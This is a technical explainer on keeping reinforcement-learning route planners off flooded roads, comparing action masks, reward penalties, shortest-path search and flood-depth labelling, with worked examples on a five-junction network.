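# Keeping a reinforcement-learning route planner off flooded roads: action masks, penalties and checks

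## What does a "no flooded roads" rule ask of a learned route planner?

Route planning means choosing a sequence of roads from a starting point to a destination. Navigation software usually does this by searching a map for the quickest path. In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, a program instead makes choices, usually in a simulator, receives a number called the reward after each one, and gradually learns to make choices that lead to more reward. Researchers have built route planners that learn this way for city traffic, for evacuations and, in several recent projects, for floods and storm surges.

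A learned route planner picks a road because similar choices earned reward in training. Whether it also avoids flooded roads depends on what its developers built in. They can remove flooded roads from its choices before it picks (an action mask), subtract reward whenever it enters one (a penalty), or have a separate program test the chosen road or route and reject it if it breaks the rule (a post-hoc check). The rule "do not enter flooded roads" doesn't specify whether saving a lot of time excuses a breach, whether breaches in a simulator count, or whether good behaviour on average is enough. Developers have to decide these points before choosing among the methods.

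The problem also occurs outside simulators. In April 2026 the robotaxi company Waymo filed a recall of 3,791 vehicles because its software could let a car slow down and then drive into standing water on higher-speed roads, as the Los Angeles Times reported in *Waymo recalls thousands of its driverless cars* (2026). The recall concerns Waymo's automated driving system, not a learned route planner specifically, but the rule is meant to prevent the same outcome, a car in a flooded lane.

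### The example network

Route-planning software turns a map into a graph, in which junctions are nodes and the roads between them are edges. Each edge has a weight, such as its length or driving time. *Graph Neural Networks for Travel Distance Estimation and Route Recommendation* (Liu and Meidani, 2025) represents coastal cities this way to estimate how floods delay evacuation. *A reinforcement learning-based routing algorithm for large street networks* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) does the same for Houston and New York City, and also includes each road's speed limit and slope. In this report, an edge is a road segment that the planner can choose to enter.

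The calculations below use one network with five junctions. The trip always runs from S to G, and every segment is two-way except A→C.

| Road segment | Minutes | Case 1 | Case 2 | Case 3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| S–A | 2 | dry | dry | dry |
| A–G | 3 | flooded | flooded | flooded |
| A→C (one-way) | 3 | dry | flooded | dry |
| C–G | 4 | dry | dry | floods at minute 4 |
| S–B | 4 | dry | dry | dry |
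| B–G | 8 | dry | dry | dry |
| Best dry route from S | | S-A-C-G, 9 | S-B-G, 12 | S-B-G, 12 |

Without flooding, the route S-A-G takes 5 minutes. In Case 1, water covers A–G, and the best dry route goes through C and takes 9 minutes. In Case 2, A→C is flooded too, so the vehicle must go through B, which takes 12 minutes from S. A vehicle that has already driven to A must turn back and needs 2 + 4 + 8 = 14 minutes to reach G.

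Case 3 is about timing. At minute 0 the 9-minute route through C looks dry from end to end, but C–G floods at minute 4. A vehicle that takes this route reaches C at minute 5 and cannot turn back because A→C is one-way. C at minute 5 is a dead end, meaning a place and time from which every onward route breaks the rule. To stay safe, the vehicle had to take the slower road through B, either by choosing it at S or by turning round at A, which would add 4 minutes.

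### Route choice as a Markov decision process

Reinforcement learning treats a trip through such a network as a Markov decision process (MDP), a model of sequential decisions under uncertainty. At each step, the planner takes an action, receives a reward and moves to a new state. The probability of reaching each new state depends only on the current state and the action.

For that last condition to hold, the state has to contain everything that affects what can happen next. On the example network, this means the junction, the time and a flood label for each segment. The label is the planner's record of whether the segment is flooded, dry or unknown. It comes from sensors, reports or forecasts, and may differ from the real road. If the state left out the time, the planner would treat C at minute 3, when the exit is still open, the same as C at minute 5, when it is closed.

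The action is the next road segment. Li and colleagues give their planner three actions at a junction: left, straight on and right. *Effective storm surge risk assessment and deep reinforcement learning based evacuation planning* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2025) instead divides a coastal district in southern China into 16-by-16-metre cells and lets the planner step to any of the eight neighbouring cells. In that model, every step has one certain result. On real streets, S–A may take 2 minutes one day and 6 another, and the transition probabilities have to reflect that.

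The reward on the example network is −1 per minute, so the two-minute segment S–A gives −2. The return of a trip is the sum of its rewards, which here is the travel time with a minus sign. (Many algorithms shrink later rewards by a discount factor slightly below 1, but the examples don't.) The policy is the learned rule that gives each possible next road segment a score or probability in the current situation. The value of a state is the expected return from there onwards under that policy.

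With all roads dry and the best possible policy, A has a value of −3 and B a value of −8. At S, entering S–A is worth −2 − 3 = −5 and entering S–B is worth −4 − 8 = −12, so the planner heads for A. These values don't account for flooding. Suppose A–G floods, but the simulator still lets vehicles through in 3 minutes and the reward stays the same. Entering A–G from A is still worth −3, against −7 for A→C, so the planner maximises its reward by driving into the flood.

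### How the planner learns

In value learning, the planner estimates what each action is worth in each state and then takes the action with the highest estimate. The best-known method, Q-learning, stores an estimate Q(s, a) for every state s and action a, and corrects it after each step:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [ r + max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a) ]

Here r is the reward just received, s′ is the new state, the maximum is taken over the actions available there, and α sets the size of the correction. Suppose the planner rates S–A at −9 and the best action at A at −3. It drives S–A in 2 minutes, which implies a value of −2 − 3 = −5, and with α = 0.5 the estimate moves halfway there, to −7. The next such trip brings it to −6. During training the planner also sometimes picks actions at random, since otherwise it would never learn the value of untried roads. A table of estimates becomes unmanageable on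 a large map, so Liu and colleagues replace it with a neural network, called a deep Q-network. The network takes as input the roads, shelters, risks and distances within 160 metres and outputs eight numbers, one for each possible step.

Policy-gradient learning adjusts the probabilities directly, without the table of values. The policy gives every action a score, and a function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities (Huang and Ontañón, 2020, *A Closer Look at Invalid Action Masking in Policy Gradient Algorithms*). After a trip, the algorithm raises the scores of the actions taken if the return was better than usual and lowers them if it was worse. At A the planner has three options: A–G, A→C, and back to S. Equal scores give each a probability of one third. If the planner picks A–G and finishes in 3 minutes, when trips from A have averaged 6, the return is 3 better than usual.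 With a step size of 0.1, the score of A–G rises by 0.1 × 3 × ⅔ = 0.2 and the other two fall by 0.1 each. This raises the probability of A–G to about 40% and leaves the others near 30%. Li and colleagues use proximal policy optimisation, a widely adopted variant that discourages large changes. Once an update has changed an action's probability by a set proportion, typically 10 or 20%, pushing it further brings no benefit.

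Both of these flood planners choose turn by turn, checking the new state each time the vehicle enters a segment. Other planners produce a whole route before departure. *Vision-Assisted Foundation Model for Solving Multi-Task Vehicle Routing Problems* (2026) describes one that also picks its stops one after another, but its reward is based on the total length of the finished route, which training compares with the average over other routes. *GREAT-EER* (2026) describes an evacuation planner whose reward is based on how many people a complete set of tours brings out.

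A learned model can also produce a whole route without reinforcement learning. Liu and Meidani train a neural network to estimate every junction's distance from the start. A short routine then traces the route back from the destination, moving each time to the neighbour with the smallest estimated distance. As printed, the routine leaves out the length of the connecting segment. In Case 1 it would therefore step back from G to B, which is 4 minutes from S, rather than to C, which is 5 minutes from S, and return the 12-minute route instead of the 9-minute one.

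Anyone can inspect a whole route before the vehicle leaves, but flooding can change during the trip. In Case 3, the route S-A-C-G passes a check against the flood labels at minute 0, yet the vehicle runs into water at minute 5. A turn-by-turn planner gets fresh labels at each junction, which helps at A, where the vehicle can still turn round, but no longer helps at C.

### Hard and soft constraints

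A hard constraint is a rule that the planner must not break, however much travel time that would save. A soft constraint only adds a penalty for breaking the rule, so the planner still breaks it when the gain exceeds the penalty.

Case 1 shows the difference between a penalty and a hard constraint. Driving through the flooded segment A–G saves 4 minutes over the best dry route, S-A-C-G. If the penalty for entering a flooded segment is equivalent to 3 minutes, S-A-G scores −5 − 3 = −8 and S-A-C-G scores −9, so the planner takes the flooded route, as designed. A hard constraint rules out S-A-G however much time it would save.

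Published flood planners often rely on soft constraints, even in papers that describe safety as the first priority. Liu and colleagues subtract 1 for every step and a further 32 for entering a cell of very high risk, so the added penalty for one such cell equals the step penalty for 32 cells, or roughly 500 metres of road. Li and colleagues give +1 for reaching the destination and subtract at most 1 per step for closeness to dangerous flooding. They write that the planner can learn to take a faster road when its distance from the water is acceptable. An earlier paper, *Adaptive Reinforcement Learning Model for Simulation of Urban Mobility during Crises* (2020), uses a reward table in which map areas with more flooded segments have more negative entries. Its aim was to reproduce how people moved during Hurricane Harvey, and a soft constraint is arguably the right model for that because real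 drivers also weigh water against time.

Some rules fit neither definition. *A Review of Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2022) describes an older classification with a separate class for probabilistic constraints, which limit the chance of breaking a rule. Such a limit allows some use of flooded roads but does not trade it against travel time. It concerns a second question, which is when and how often the rule must hold.

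### In training, on average, or on every trip

Breaking the rule during training in a simulator harms nobody, and a planner that learns from penalties has to enter flooded segments to discover the penalty. Some researchers nevertheless require such rules to hold from the first step of learning. *Safe Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) gives planetary exploration and healthcare as applications, where the learning happens on real equipment or real patients. A flood planner needs the rule to hold throughout learning if it keeps learning from live trips, but not if it trains only in simulation.

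The most common formal requirement for a trained planner is a limit on its average cost per trip. *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wachi, Shen and Sui, 2024) describes seven ways to write a safety rule into a constrained MDP, which adds a cost to the usual reward. Let the cost be 1 whenever the vehicle enters a flooded segment and 0 otherwise. Under an expected-cost constraint, the goal is then the highest return among policies whose average total cost per trip stays below a threshold.

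A threshold of 0.01 allows 100 entries into flooded segments per 10,000 trips. One planner might reach this limit by entering a single flooded segment on each of 100 trips, another by driving through four in a row on each of 25 trips. Their violation rates (the share of trips on which the vehicle enters a segment that is really flooded) are 1% and 0.25%. The average number of entries per trip also depends heavily on the weather. If water lies on the quickest route on only 1 trip in 100, and covers one segment of it, a planner that ignores floods stays within the limit.

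Limiting the share of trips that enter a flooded segment (the violation rate) is different from limiting the average number of entries per trip (the expected cost). The violation rate can never exceed the average, because every trip with a violation adds at least one entry. *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses a relation of this kind to choose costs so that, without discounting, keeping the average within its limit also keeps the probability of a violation within a chosen bound. But keeping the violation rate within a limit does not keep the average within the same limit. For example, a planner that enters four flooded segments on 1% of its trips meets a 1% limit on the violation rate but averages 0.04 entries per trip, four times the 0.01 that the expected-cost constraint allows.

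The strictest forms in Wachi and colleagues' list require the cost to stay within its threshold at every step with probability 1, which is what most people would take "do not enter flooded roads" to mean. *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs* (2025) describes such constraints as much harder to handle than limits on cumulative cost, and notes that developers often enforce them with mechanisms outside the learned policy, such as safety filters. In theory, an expected-cost constraint with a threshold of zero is equivalent, because costs that are never negative can average zero only if they are always zero. However, measuring an average of zero over a finite number of test trips does not prove that the expected cost is zero.

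Probability 1 is also defined within the model. The simulator counts a violation based on its own definition of "flooded", and on a real trip the planner has only its flood labels. If A–G is labelled "dry" but is under water, a planner that has never broken the rule in simulation can still route a vehicle through it. Compliance on every real trip therefore requires both correct labels and a planner that never enters a segment labelled "flooded".

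### Deleting the flooded roads and searching

There is a plain alternative to training anything. Delete the flooded segments from the graph and run a shortest-path search on what remains.

The standard method is Dijkstra's algorithm. It records the best known time to each junction, repeatedly settles the unsettled junction with the smallest time, making that time final, and checks whether going through it improves the times of its neighbours. In Case 1, with A–G deleted, the search starts at S and finds A at 2 minutes and B at 4. It settles A first, which puts C at 5, and then B, which puts G at 12. Settling C lowers G's time to 5 + 4 = 9 minutes. No unsettled junction has a smaller time, so 9 is final and the route is S-A-C-G.

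The search cannot return a route that uses A–G, because A–G is no longer in the graph. This makes the flood rule a hard constraint without any training, subject to the same condition about the labels. If no dry route exists, the search finds none, and the software can report that. Case 3 can still occur if the operator deletes only the roads flooded at minute 0, because the search then returns S-A-C-G and sends the vehicle into the dead end. Given a forecast that C–G closes at minute 4, a search that tracks arrival times rejects that route and finds S-B-G.

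On a fixed map with known travel times, it is hard to see what training adds. Liu and colleagues compared their planner's routes on such a map with the best routes, which they found by enumeration. The planner found the best route from 668 of 1,000 starting points, and most of its other routes differed only slightly from the best ones. That is respectable for a planner that has information only about the 160 metres around it, but a search that uses the whole map finds the best route every time.

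One reason to train a planner is uncertainty, which a single search handles less well. *Trip Planning for Autonomous Vehicles with Wireless Data Transfer Needs* (2023) points out that deterministic planning assumes static and complete information, while traffic changes by the hour and day. If C–G floods in some storms and stays open in others, a planner trained on thousands of simulated storms may learn to avoid C in heavy rain, even without a forecast for C–G. Someone who knew the probabilities could calculate the best policy directly, but training needs only a simulator that produces storms in about the right proportions.

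Large numbers of vehicles are another reason to use a learned planner. In Case 1, a separate search for each car sends them all along S-A-C-G, and if there are enough of them, the trip takes longer than 9 minutes. Coordinating an evacuation is much harder than finding one path. *GREAT-EER* uses reinforcement learning because, for its version of the task, there are no strong rules of thumb or exact methods to supply examples of good answers. Its task also includes uncertain travel times, and a plan earns no reward if its vehicle exceeds the permitted time.

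Speed is the weakest argument for using a learned planner in a single vehicle, but a better one in a planning office. Liu and Meidani consider Dijkstra's algorithm too slow for large road networks, and their neural network estimates distances with an average error below 2% on artificial networks of 1,000 to 100,000 junctions. Speed matters to someone who has to evaluate many flood scenarios for a whole city. Li and colleagues argue that conventional methods must recalculate the route whenever the road network changes, but for one car on a city map a new search takes a fraction of a second. It would take an experiment to find out whether a trained planner does better than rerunning a search with each new flood report.

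## How does the planner know that a road is flooded?

A planner can identify flooded roads only by their labels, so the most that developers can enforce in software is "do not enter segments labelled flooded". Each label depends on a water depth, a threshold above which that depth counts as flooded, and a time stamp, and any of these can be wrong.

### From water depth to label

Bi, Alvarez Castro and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing transport resilience to heavy rainfall*, carry out these steps in a simulation of a severe rainstorm over Tyne and Wear in north-east England. Their flood model calculates water depths on a 5-metre grid and produces a new map every 20 minutes. They overlay each map on the road network and assign each road link the greatest water depth found on it. They ignore water shallower than 1 cm. From there, the maximum speed falls as the water gets deeper, reaching zero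 at 30 cm, which closes the link. Using the deepest point is cautious, because a deep puddle on one side of the road can close the whole link.

The relation between water depth and driving speed comes from *The impact of flooding on road transport* (Pregnolato, Ford and colleagues, 2017). They fitted a curve to video observations and to figures from earlier experiments and safety literature, and it accounts for about 95% of the variation in those data. Earlier models usually treated a road as either fully open or fully closed, although drivers often use flooded roads at reduced speed. Some models closed a road at 20 cm of water and others at 30 cm. A common convention was to close it once water covered the crown, the high point in the middle, which takes between 3.4 and 22.2 cm depending on the width and slope of the lane.

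Shallow water therefore lengthens a segment's travel time before it closes the segment. On the example network, water that halved the speed on A–G would raise its travel time from 3 to 6 minutes. The route S-A-G would then take 8 minutes, still less than the 9 minutes through C. If the water cut the speed to a third, S-A-G would take 11 minutes, and the planner would choose the route through C even without a flood rule.

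According to official guidance, water well under 30 cm deep can endanger ordinary cars. North Yorkshire Fire and Rescue Service gives 10 cm as the average depth that cars can safely drive through, but Southwark Council's *During a flood* warns that four inches (about 10 cm) is enough to stop a car. Six inches (15 cm) of water reaches the underside of most passenger cars and can cause stalling and loss of control, according to *Turn Around. Don't Drown* (2016), from the US government campaign America's PrepareAthon! The Environment Agency in England says 30 cm of flowing water can float a car. The National Weather Service's *Turn Around Don't Drown* says the same depth of rushing water carries away most cars, and two feet (60 cm) carries away SUVs and trucks.

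A planner that labels segments as flooded only when the water is at least 30 cm deep would therefore send cars through water that can stall them. That cut-off may suit a simulation of traffic delays, but a safety rule for ordinary cars needs a lower one, probably between 10 and 15 cm. Even then, a depth label leaves out the current, which several of these warnings concern, and whether the road underneath has collapsed.

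The right threshold also depends on the vehicle. Electric cars have their batteries near the underbody, and Fuad and Qian (2026), in *LLM-Powered Flood Depth Estimation from Social Media Imagery*, put the depth at which water threatens them at about 15 to 25 cm. Experiments with model vehicles, summarised by Pregnolato and colleagues, led to recommended limits of 30 cm for passenger cars and 60 cm for emergency vehicles such as ambulances. If a fire engine's limit is also close to 60 cm, it can use a segment under 40 cm of water that a car must avoid. If that segment were labelled as flooded based on the limit for cars, the planner would send the fire engine on a detour, which could delay its arrival at a fire by several minutes.

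A higher threshold doesn't make the water safe for every emergency vehicle. Marine Rescue NSW's *Driving in flood waters* (2022) tells rescue drivers to document a risk assessment before they enter floodwater. They have to check their own vehicle's wading depth, whether there is an alternative, and whether they can see the road surface. A database should therefore store the water depth and apply each vehicle's threshold to it, because a road that is flooded for a hatchback may be passable for a fire engine.

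### Where the depths come from

Road-closure notices don't give the depth of the water. Fuad and Qian write that navigation services such as Google Maps and Waze rely mainly on reports of whether a road is open or closed, and that these reports often arrive late. With a notice, the planner doesn't need a depth threshold, because somebody has already decided that the road is shut. But that decision may not suit every vehicle, and a road without a notice may be one that nobody has inspected.

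Water-level gauges measure depth directly and in real time, but only where someone has installed one. Liu, Mohammadi and Taylor (2025), in *Knowledge-Guided Vision-Language Inference for Image-Based Urban Flood Depth Estimation*, describe them as costly to calibrate, sparsely distributed and prone to failure in extreme events, which is when a planner needs them most. Many official instruments monitor rivers rather than streets. The *Flood Analytics Information System (FAIS) Version 4.00 Manual* (2021), for example, describes real-time cameras that the US Geological Survey and other agencies have installed along river networks.

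Flood models can estimate current water depths on every road segment and forecast future ones. *Travel Route Planning Under Flood Inundation Conditions* (2022) describes a complete process in which rain forecasts feed models of streams and storm drains, the resulting depths determine road speeds, and a search finds routes for different departure times. To account for uncertainty in the forecast, the method offers a choice between routes that are faster on average and routes whose travel time varies less. However, flood models need detailed terrain data, calibration and a lot of computing time, and their forecasts won't account for a newly blocked drain unless someone has entered it.

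Satellites also cover large areas, but their depth estimates are too coarse to distinguish passable streets from impassable ones. *ALTIS* (2026) estimates flood depth from satellite radar and terrain data. Compared with an official depth map of Hurricane Harvey, its mean error was 17 cm where the water was up to half a metre deep, and a car may stall in less than 17 cm of water. Such estimates can still show which districts are under water.

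The most recent progress has been in methods that use street photographs. *Automatic detection of passable roads after floods* (2019) treated whether a picture shows a flood and whether a vehicle could pass as separate questions. Newer systems, such as FloodVision by Liu, Mohammadi and Taylor, estimate the depth of the water. FloodVision uses a general-purpose model that processes both images and text. The model finds cars, people and kerbs in the picture, looks up the usual heights of parts such as wheel arches or knees, and works out how much of them is under water. On 654 photographs from residents of New York City and its surroundings, the mean error was 8.75 cm, compared with 15.62 cm when the model did not look up heights. The reference depths were the residents' estimates, so some of the measured error may come from those estimates.

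Fuad, Qian and Zhu (2026) report a much smaller error in *Mechanistic Interpretability-Guided Selective Fine-Tuning of Vision-Language Models*. They trained a model on computer-generated street scenes, and its mean error on new scenes of the same kind was 0.40 cm. Their 300 real photographs were labelled only as no flood, less than 30 cm or more than 30 cm, so centimetre accuracy on real streets is still unproven. One smaller version of the model missed 17% of the deep floods in the photographs when given a simple instruction. When told to reason step by step, the full model and another smaller version missed none, but the collection contains few deep floods, few night scenes and few pictures without a vehicle.

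Underestimating water depth is more dangerous than overestimating it, because a flooded road can then be classed as dry. In Fuad and Qian's tests on generated scenes, the model underestimated depths of 31 to 40 cm more often than it overestimated them, probably because the wheels that serve as a scale disappear under water.

Photographs also have gaps in coverage and arrive with a delay. *Spatio-Temporal Graph Convolutional Networks for Road Network Inundation Status Prediction* (2021) points out that social media leave most road segments unobserved and mainly show current flooding or flooding from a few hours earlier. Fixed traffic cameras are faster, but each covers only its own stretch of road.

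The vehicle's own sensors have almost no delay, but they cover only the road ahead and have trouble measuring depth. Fuad and colleagues write that makers of highly automated vehicles routinely exclude flooded roads from the conditions their vehicles are designed for, because current perception systems cannot estimate how deep the water is. Even perfect sensors would detect the water only when the vehicle was already near it. In Case 2 of the example network, a vehicle that discovers the water on reaching A needs 2 + 14 = 16 minutes for the whole trip, while one that has correct labels at S needs 12.

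### Small errors add up along a route

Suppose a route has 20 segments, all labelled dry, and each has an independent 0.1% chance of being flooded. The probability that all 20 labels are right is 0.999²⁰, or about 98%, so about 2% of trips lead into water even if the planner obeys the labels strictly. For small risks, multiplying the number of segments by the risk per segment gives nearly the same answer. To reduce the share of trips that meet water to 0.1%, the chance of error per label would have to be about 0.005%, or 1 in 20,000.

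Floods rarely affect road segments independently. If the 0.1% error rate came entirely from rare failures of the whole data feed that made every "dry" label on the route wrong at once, only 0.1% of trips would encounter flooding. A vehicle that kept driving on such a trip would enter 20 flooded segments, so the average would be 0.02 entries per trip, the same as with independent errors. Real errors probably fall somewhere between these two cases, because one blocked drain or outdated map affects neighbouring streets together.

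Fuad and Qian first tested a general-purpose model, without special training, on 13,485 pictures. It recognised 74% of the flooded scenes, and 98% of its flood reports were correct. The 98% is partly due to the mix of pictures, in which flooded scenes outnumbered dry ones by 2.6 to 1. The published results imply that the model wrongly reported a flood in about 4% of the dry scenes, well above a label error of 0.1%.

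If the same model labeled one picture of each segment in a city where 1% of segments are flooded, then in every 10,000 segments it would find 74 of the 100 flooded ones and miss 26. About 0.27% of the segments it labeled dry would be flooded, so about 5% of trips over 20 such segments would include a flooded one. It would also wrongly close almost 400 dry segments, about five for every flooded one it found. After training on flood pictures, the model made only five mistakes in 1,821 test images. If it did as well on pictures from another city and another storm, both problems would be greatly reduced.

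### Old and missing labels

A correct label becomes less reliable as it gets older. Suppose that during a storm a dry segment has a 1% chance of flooding in any given hour. An initially correct "dry" label then has a 0.1% chance of being wrong after 6 minutes and a 2% chance after two hours. On a 20-segment route, about 2% of trips would meet water with 6-minute-old labels, as before, and 33% would with two-hour-old labels. Maps that appear every 20 minutes, as in Bi and colleagues' simulation, would be too infrequent for a 0.1% limit in this storm. A forecast would have to cover the time between maps and any flooding that starts during the trip.

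"Flooded" labels also go out of date, because water drains away. If the label stays on A–G after the road has dried, a vehicle takes the 9-minute route through C instead of the open 5-minute route, and loses 4 minutes. Deleting the label after a fixed time and assuming that the road is dry would be worse. A safer design gives every label an expiry time that depends on the weather, and changes the label to "unknown" when that time passes.

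Developers then have to decide what the planner may do with unknown segments. Suppose that in Case 1, with A–G flooded, nobody has checked A→C. If "unknown" counts as flooded, the vehicle takes the 12-minute route through B. If it counts as dry, the vehicle goes to A, and the trip takes 9 minutes if A→C is dry. If A→C is flooded and the driver or the sensors can see this from A, the vehicle turns back and the trip takes 16 minutes. Trying A is then faster on average as long as the chance of flooding is below 3/7, about 43%. But if nobody can see the water from A, the vehicle will drive onto A→C even when it is flooded, so a hard constraint has to treat "unknown" as "flooded".

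Closing every road without a current label could leave few usable routes across a city. Even if 90% of segments had a current label and all of those were dry, a 20-segment route would be fully known only 12% of the time. A flood model can fill these gaps with an estimated depth, so that a street on a hill stays open and an underpass closes. The planner can also receive "unknown" as a separate input and learn how often such roads are flooded. This works only if labels are missing in the simulator for the same reasons as in the real city. In a storm, the segments without reports may be the ones that nobody can reach.

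### Choosing a cautious threshold

Because depth estimates contain errors, developers may want to label a segment as flooded at a depth below the vehicle's limit. For example, a car might have a limit of 15 cm and depth estimates with FloodVision's mean error of 8.75 cm. If the errors follow a bell curve centred on zero, their standard deviation is about 11 cm. This is a simplification, since estimated depths cannot fall below zero and models tend to underestimate deep water. The table shows the two kinds of mistake for three thresholds.

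| Label as flooded from | Chance that a road under 20 cm is labelled dry | Chance that a road under 2 cm is labelled flooded |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 15 cm | 32% | 12% |
| 10 cm | 18% | 23% |
| 5 cm | 9% | 39% |

Lowering the threshold from 15 to 5 cm prevents more than two-thirds of the dangerous mistakes, but more than triples how often the planner wrongly closes roads that are merely wet. The best threshold depends on whether a detour exists and how much longer it is. An ambulance service may accept a threshold closer to its vehicles' real limit than a taxi company would.

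Better measurements reduce both kinds of mistake. If four photographs of the same street had independent errors, averaging their depth estimates would halve the standard deviation of the error. At a threshold of 10 cm, the chance of labelling the deeper road dry would fall from 18% to 3%, and the chance of closing the wet one from 23% to 7%. Four pictures of the same half-submerged car would help much less, because they would probably share the same error. Errors in a gauge reading or a model forecast for the same street are more likely to have different causes from those in the photographs.

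## How does an action mask keep the planner off flooded roads?

Once every road segment has a flood label, an action mask can remove the flooded segments from the planner's options. Whether developers also apply the mask during training, and in which calculations, affects what the planner learns and how good its routes are.

### From labels to a choice

At junction A in Case 1, suppose the policy's neural network gives A–G a score of 2, A→C a score of 1 and the road back to S a score of 0. Softmax raises e (about 2.718) to the power of each score and divides each result by their total. The total is 7.389 + 2.718 + 1 = 11.107, so A–G gets a probability of 7.389 / 11.107 = 0.665. Without a mask, the vehicle would drive into the flood about two times in three.

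With a mask, the program goes through four steps:

1. It reads the labels of the three segments and finds that A–G is flooded.
2. It replaces the score of A–G with a very large negative number. Huang and Ontañón give −100,000,000 as an example.
3. It applies softmax to the new scores.
4. It picks a segment at random according to the resulting probabilities, or simply takes the most probable one.

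| Segment from A | Score | Probability without mask | Score after masking | Probability with mask |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A–G (flooded) | 2 | 0.665 | −100,000,000 | 0 |
| A→C | 1 | 0.245 | 1 | 0.731 |
| A–S | 0 | 0.090 | 0 | 0.269 |

e raised to the masked score is so small that a computer rounds it to exactly zero. A–C remains 2.72 times as likely as A–S, because the mask doesn't change the scores of the permitted roads. If the masked score were only −20, the flooded road A–G would keep a probability of about 1 in 1.8 billion, and if the network scored every other road below −20, A–G would become the most likely choice.

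The mask is separate from the network, so an operator can close a road by changing its label, without retraining the network. The mask also blocks turns that don't exist. A planner that always chooses between left, straight on and right needs a mask at every T-junction, even when no roads are flooded.

### Updating the policy with the mask in place

The size of a policy-gradient update depends on the action probabilities. A mask changes these probabilities, and the update has to use the values after masking.

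Suppose the masked planner takes A→C and reaches G in 7 minutes, when trips from A have averaged 9, so the return is 2 above average. With a step size of 0.1, the score of A→C rises by 0.1 × 2 × (1 − 0.731) = 0.054, and the score of A→S falls by 0.1 × 2 × 0.269 = 0.054. The score of A→G stays at 2 because the mask replaces it with a constant before the probabilities are computed, so changing it would not affect them.

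Huang and Ontañón prove that the update computed with the mask is still a valid policy gradient, which means that, on average, it points in the direction that most quickly increases the masked policy's expected return. The policy-gradient theorem requires the action probabilities to change smoothly as the network's parameters change. They still do with the mask, because in any one state it either leaves a score unchanged or replaces it with a constant, and both operations are smooth. The theorem therefore applies to the masked policy, even though that policy gives some actions a probability of practically zero.

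A program can easily get this wrong by using the mask to choose the road but not to update the policy. On the same trip, the score of A→C would then rise by 0.1 × 2 × (1 − 0.245) = 0.151, while A–G would fall by 0.133 and A–S by only 0.018. Almost nine-tenths of the downward correction would go to A–G, which the vehicle could not have taken. The mistake also affects proximal policy optimisation, which limits how far each update changes a probability. If the program records a probability of 0.731 when the vehicle chooses A→C and later recalculates it without the mask as 0.245, the probability seems to have fallen by two-thirds before any learning has taken place.

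Huang and Ontañón tested this mistake, which they call naive masking, in a computer game. The final scores were about as good as with correct masking, and better on one map, so a developer who checked only those scores could miss the error. But each update changed the policy far more than under any other method, and on the largest map the agent needed 49% of the training run to solve the task, compared with 18% with correct masking. To avoid the error, the program should store the mask with every recorded step, because the flood labels may change before the update.

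If the planner learned on dry days to give A–G a score of 2, correctly masking A–G on later trips does not directly lower that score. If someone then switches the mask off, the planner may go back to entering the flood two times in three. Good behaviour under a mask is therefore no evidence that the policy itself has learned to avoid water, and this also makes the policy harder to inspect.

### Updating values with the mask in place

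In Q-learning, the mask has to apply both when the planner chooses a road and when the update rule computes max Q(s′, a′). That maximum must cover only the segments permitted at the next junction.

Case 2, where both A–G and A→C are flooded, shows what happens if the mask is missing from the update. Suppose every estimate starts at 0. The mask prevents the planner from trying A–G, so the estimate for A–G stays at 0, while the estimates for roads it does try become negative. The maximum estimate at A is therefore 0, and the update values S–A at −2 + 0 = −2. The true value is −16, because the vehicle has to turn back at A.

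The table gives S–A a value of −2 and the route through B a value of −12, so the planner wrongly prefers S–A. At A, the mask leaves only the road back to S. The value of S–A is still −2 when the vehicle returns to S, so it sets off for A again. It drives back and forth without ever entering a flooded road or reaching G.

When the update applies the mask, the only permitted action at A is the road back, which is worth −2 − 12 = −14. The estimate for S–A then settles at −2 − 14 = −16, so the planner chooses S–B. Starting values of 0 cause no lasting error on permitted roads, because the planner eventually tries those roads and corrects their estimates.

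The same problem arises if developers train a planner on dry roads and add the mask afterwards. Its table still gives S–A a value of −5, based on a route that the mask now blocks. In *Deep Constrained Q-learning*, Kalweit, Huegle and colleagues (2020) prove with a small example that a planner can miss the best permitted route if the mask is applied only when it chooses an action. In their example, the best route has a return of 3 but passes through an unsafe state. A planner trained without the constraint starts along that route, is blocked by the mask at a fork and gets a return of 1. A planner trained with the mask in its updates takes a different branch early on and gets 2.

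Masked updates can also save training time. Kalweit and colleagues increased the number of tempting but unsafe branches in their example. Masked learning needed 25% fewer samples than ordinary Q-learning when there was one such branch, and up to 90% fewer when there were ten. They gave the ordinary version an infinitely large penalty for unsafe states, so too small a penalty doesn't explain the difference.

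### Roads that are only sometimes open

A planner that trains on many storms also learns from masked updates how often roads are open. Suppose A–G and A→C always flood together, and their labels reach the vehicle only when it arrives at A. A trip that goes to A first then takes 5 minutes if the roads are open and 16 minutes if they are closed. The planner learns to head for A only if the roads are open in more than 4/11 of storms, or about 36%. If the updates ignored the mask, it would always head for A.

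Boutilier, Cohen and colleagues (2018) prove in *Planning and Learning with Stochastic Action Sets* that masked Q-learning with a table converges to the correct values if the planner keeps trying every permitted action and its corrections to those values shrink at a suitable rate. They also calculated routes on a road network in the San Francisco Bay Area with a bridge that is only sometimes open. As the bridge became less reliable, the best routes relied more on alternatives, and a plan that assumed every road was open led to longer trips.

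Their model draws a set of available actions each time the planner reaches a junction, independently of what was available before. This describes floods poorly, because a road under water at minute 2 is probably still under water at minute 10. The usual remedy is to include all the flood labels in the state, as the example network does. But each segment that may be flooded or dry doubles the number of states. The example network's six segments have 64 combinations of labels, which a table can hold, while a map with 1,000 segments has far too many.

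A real planner therefore needs a neural network, and the convergence proof no longer holds for neural networks. *Reinforcement Learning When All Actions are Not Always Available* (Chandak, Theocharous and colleagues, 2019) gives an example in which masking makes the estimates diverge. The estimates for two states share a parameter, so one is always twice the other. When the mask leaves only one action, the update moves an estimate of −5 towards −10, then −10 towards −20, and so on, although the correct value is 0. Without the mask, the estimate settles at −4, which is also wrong.

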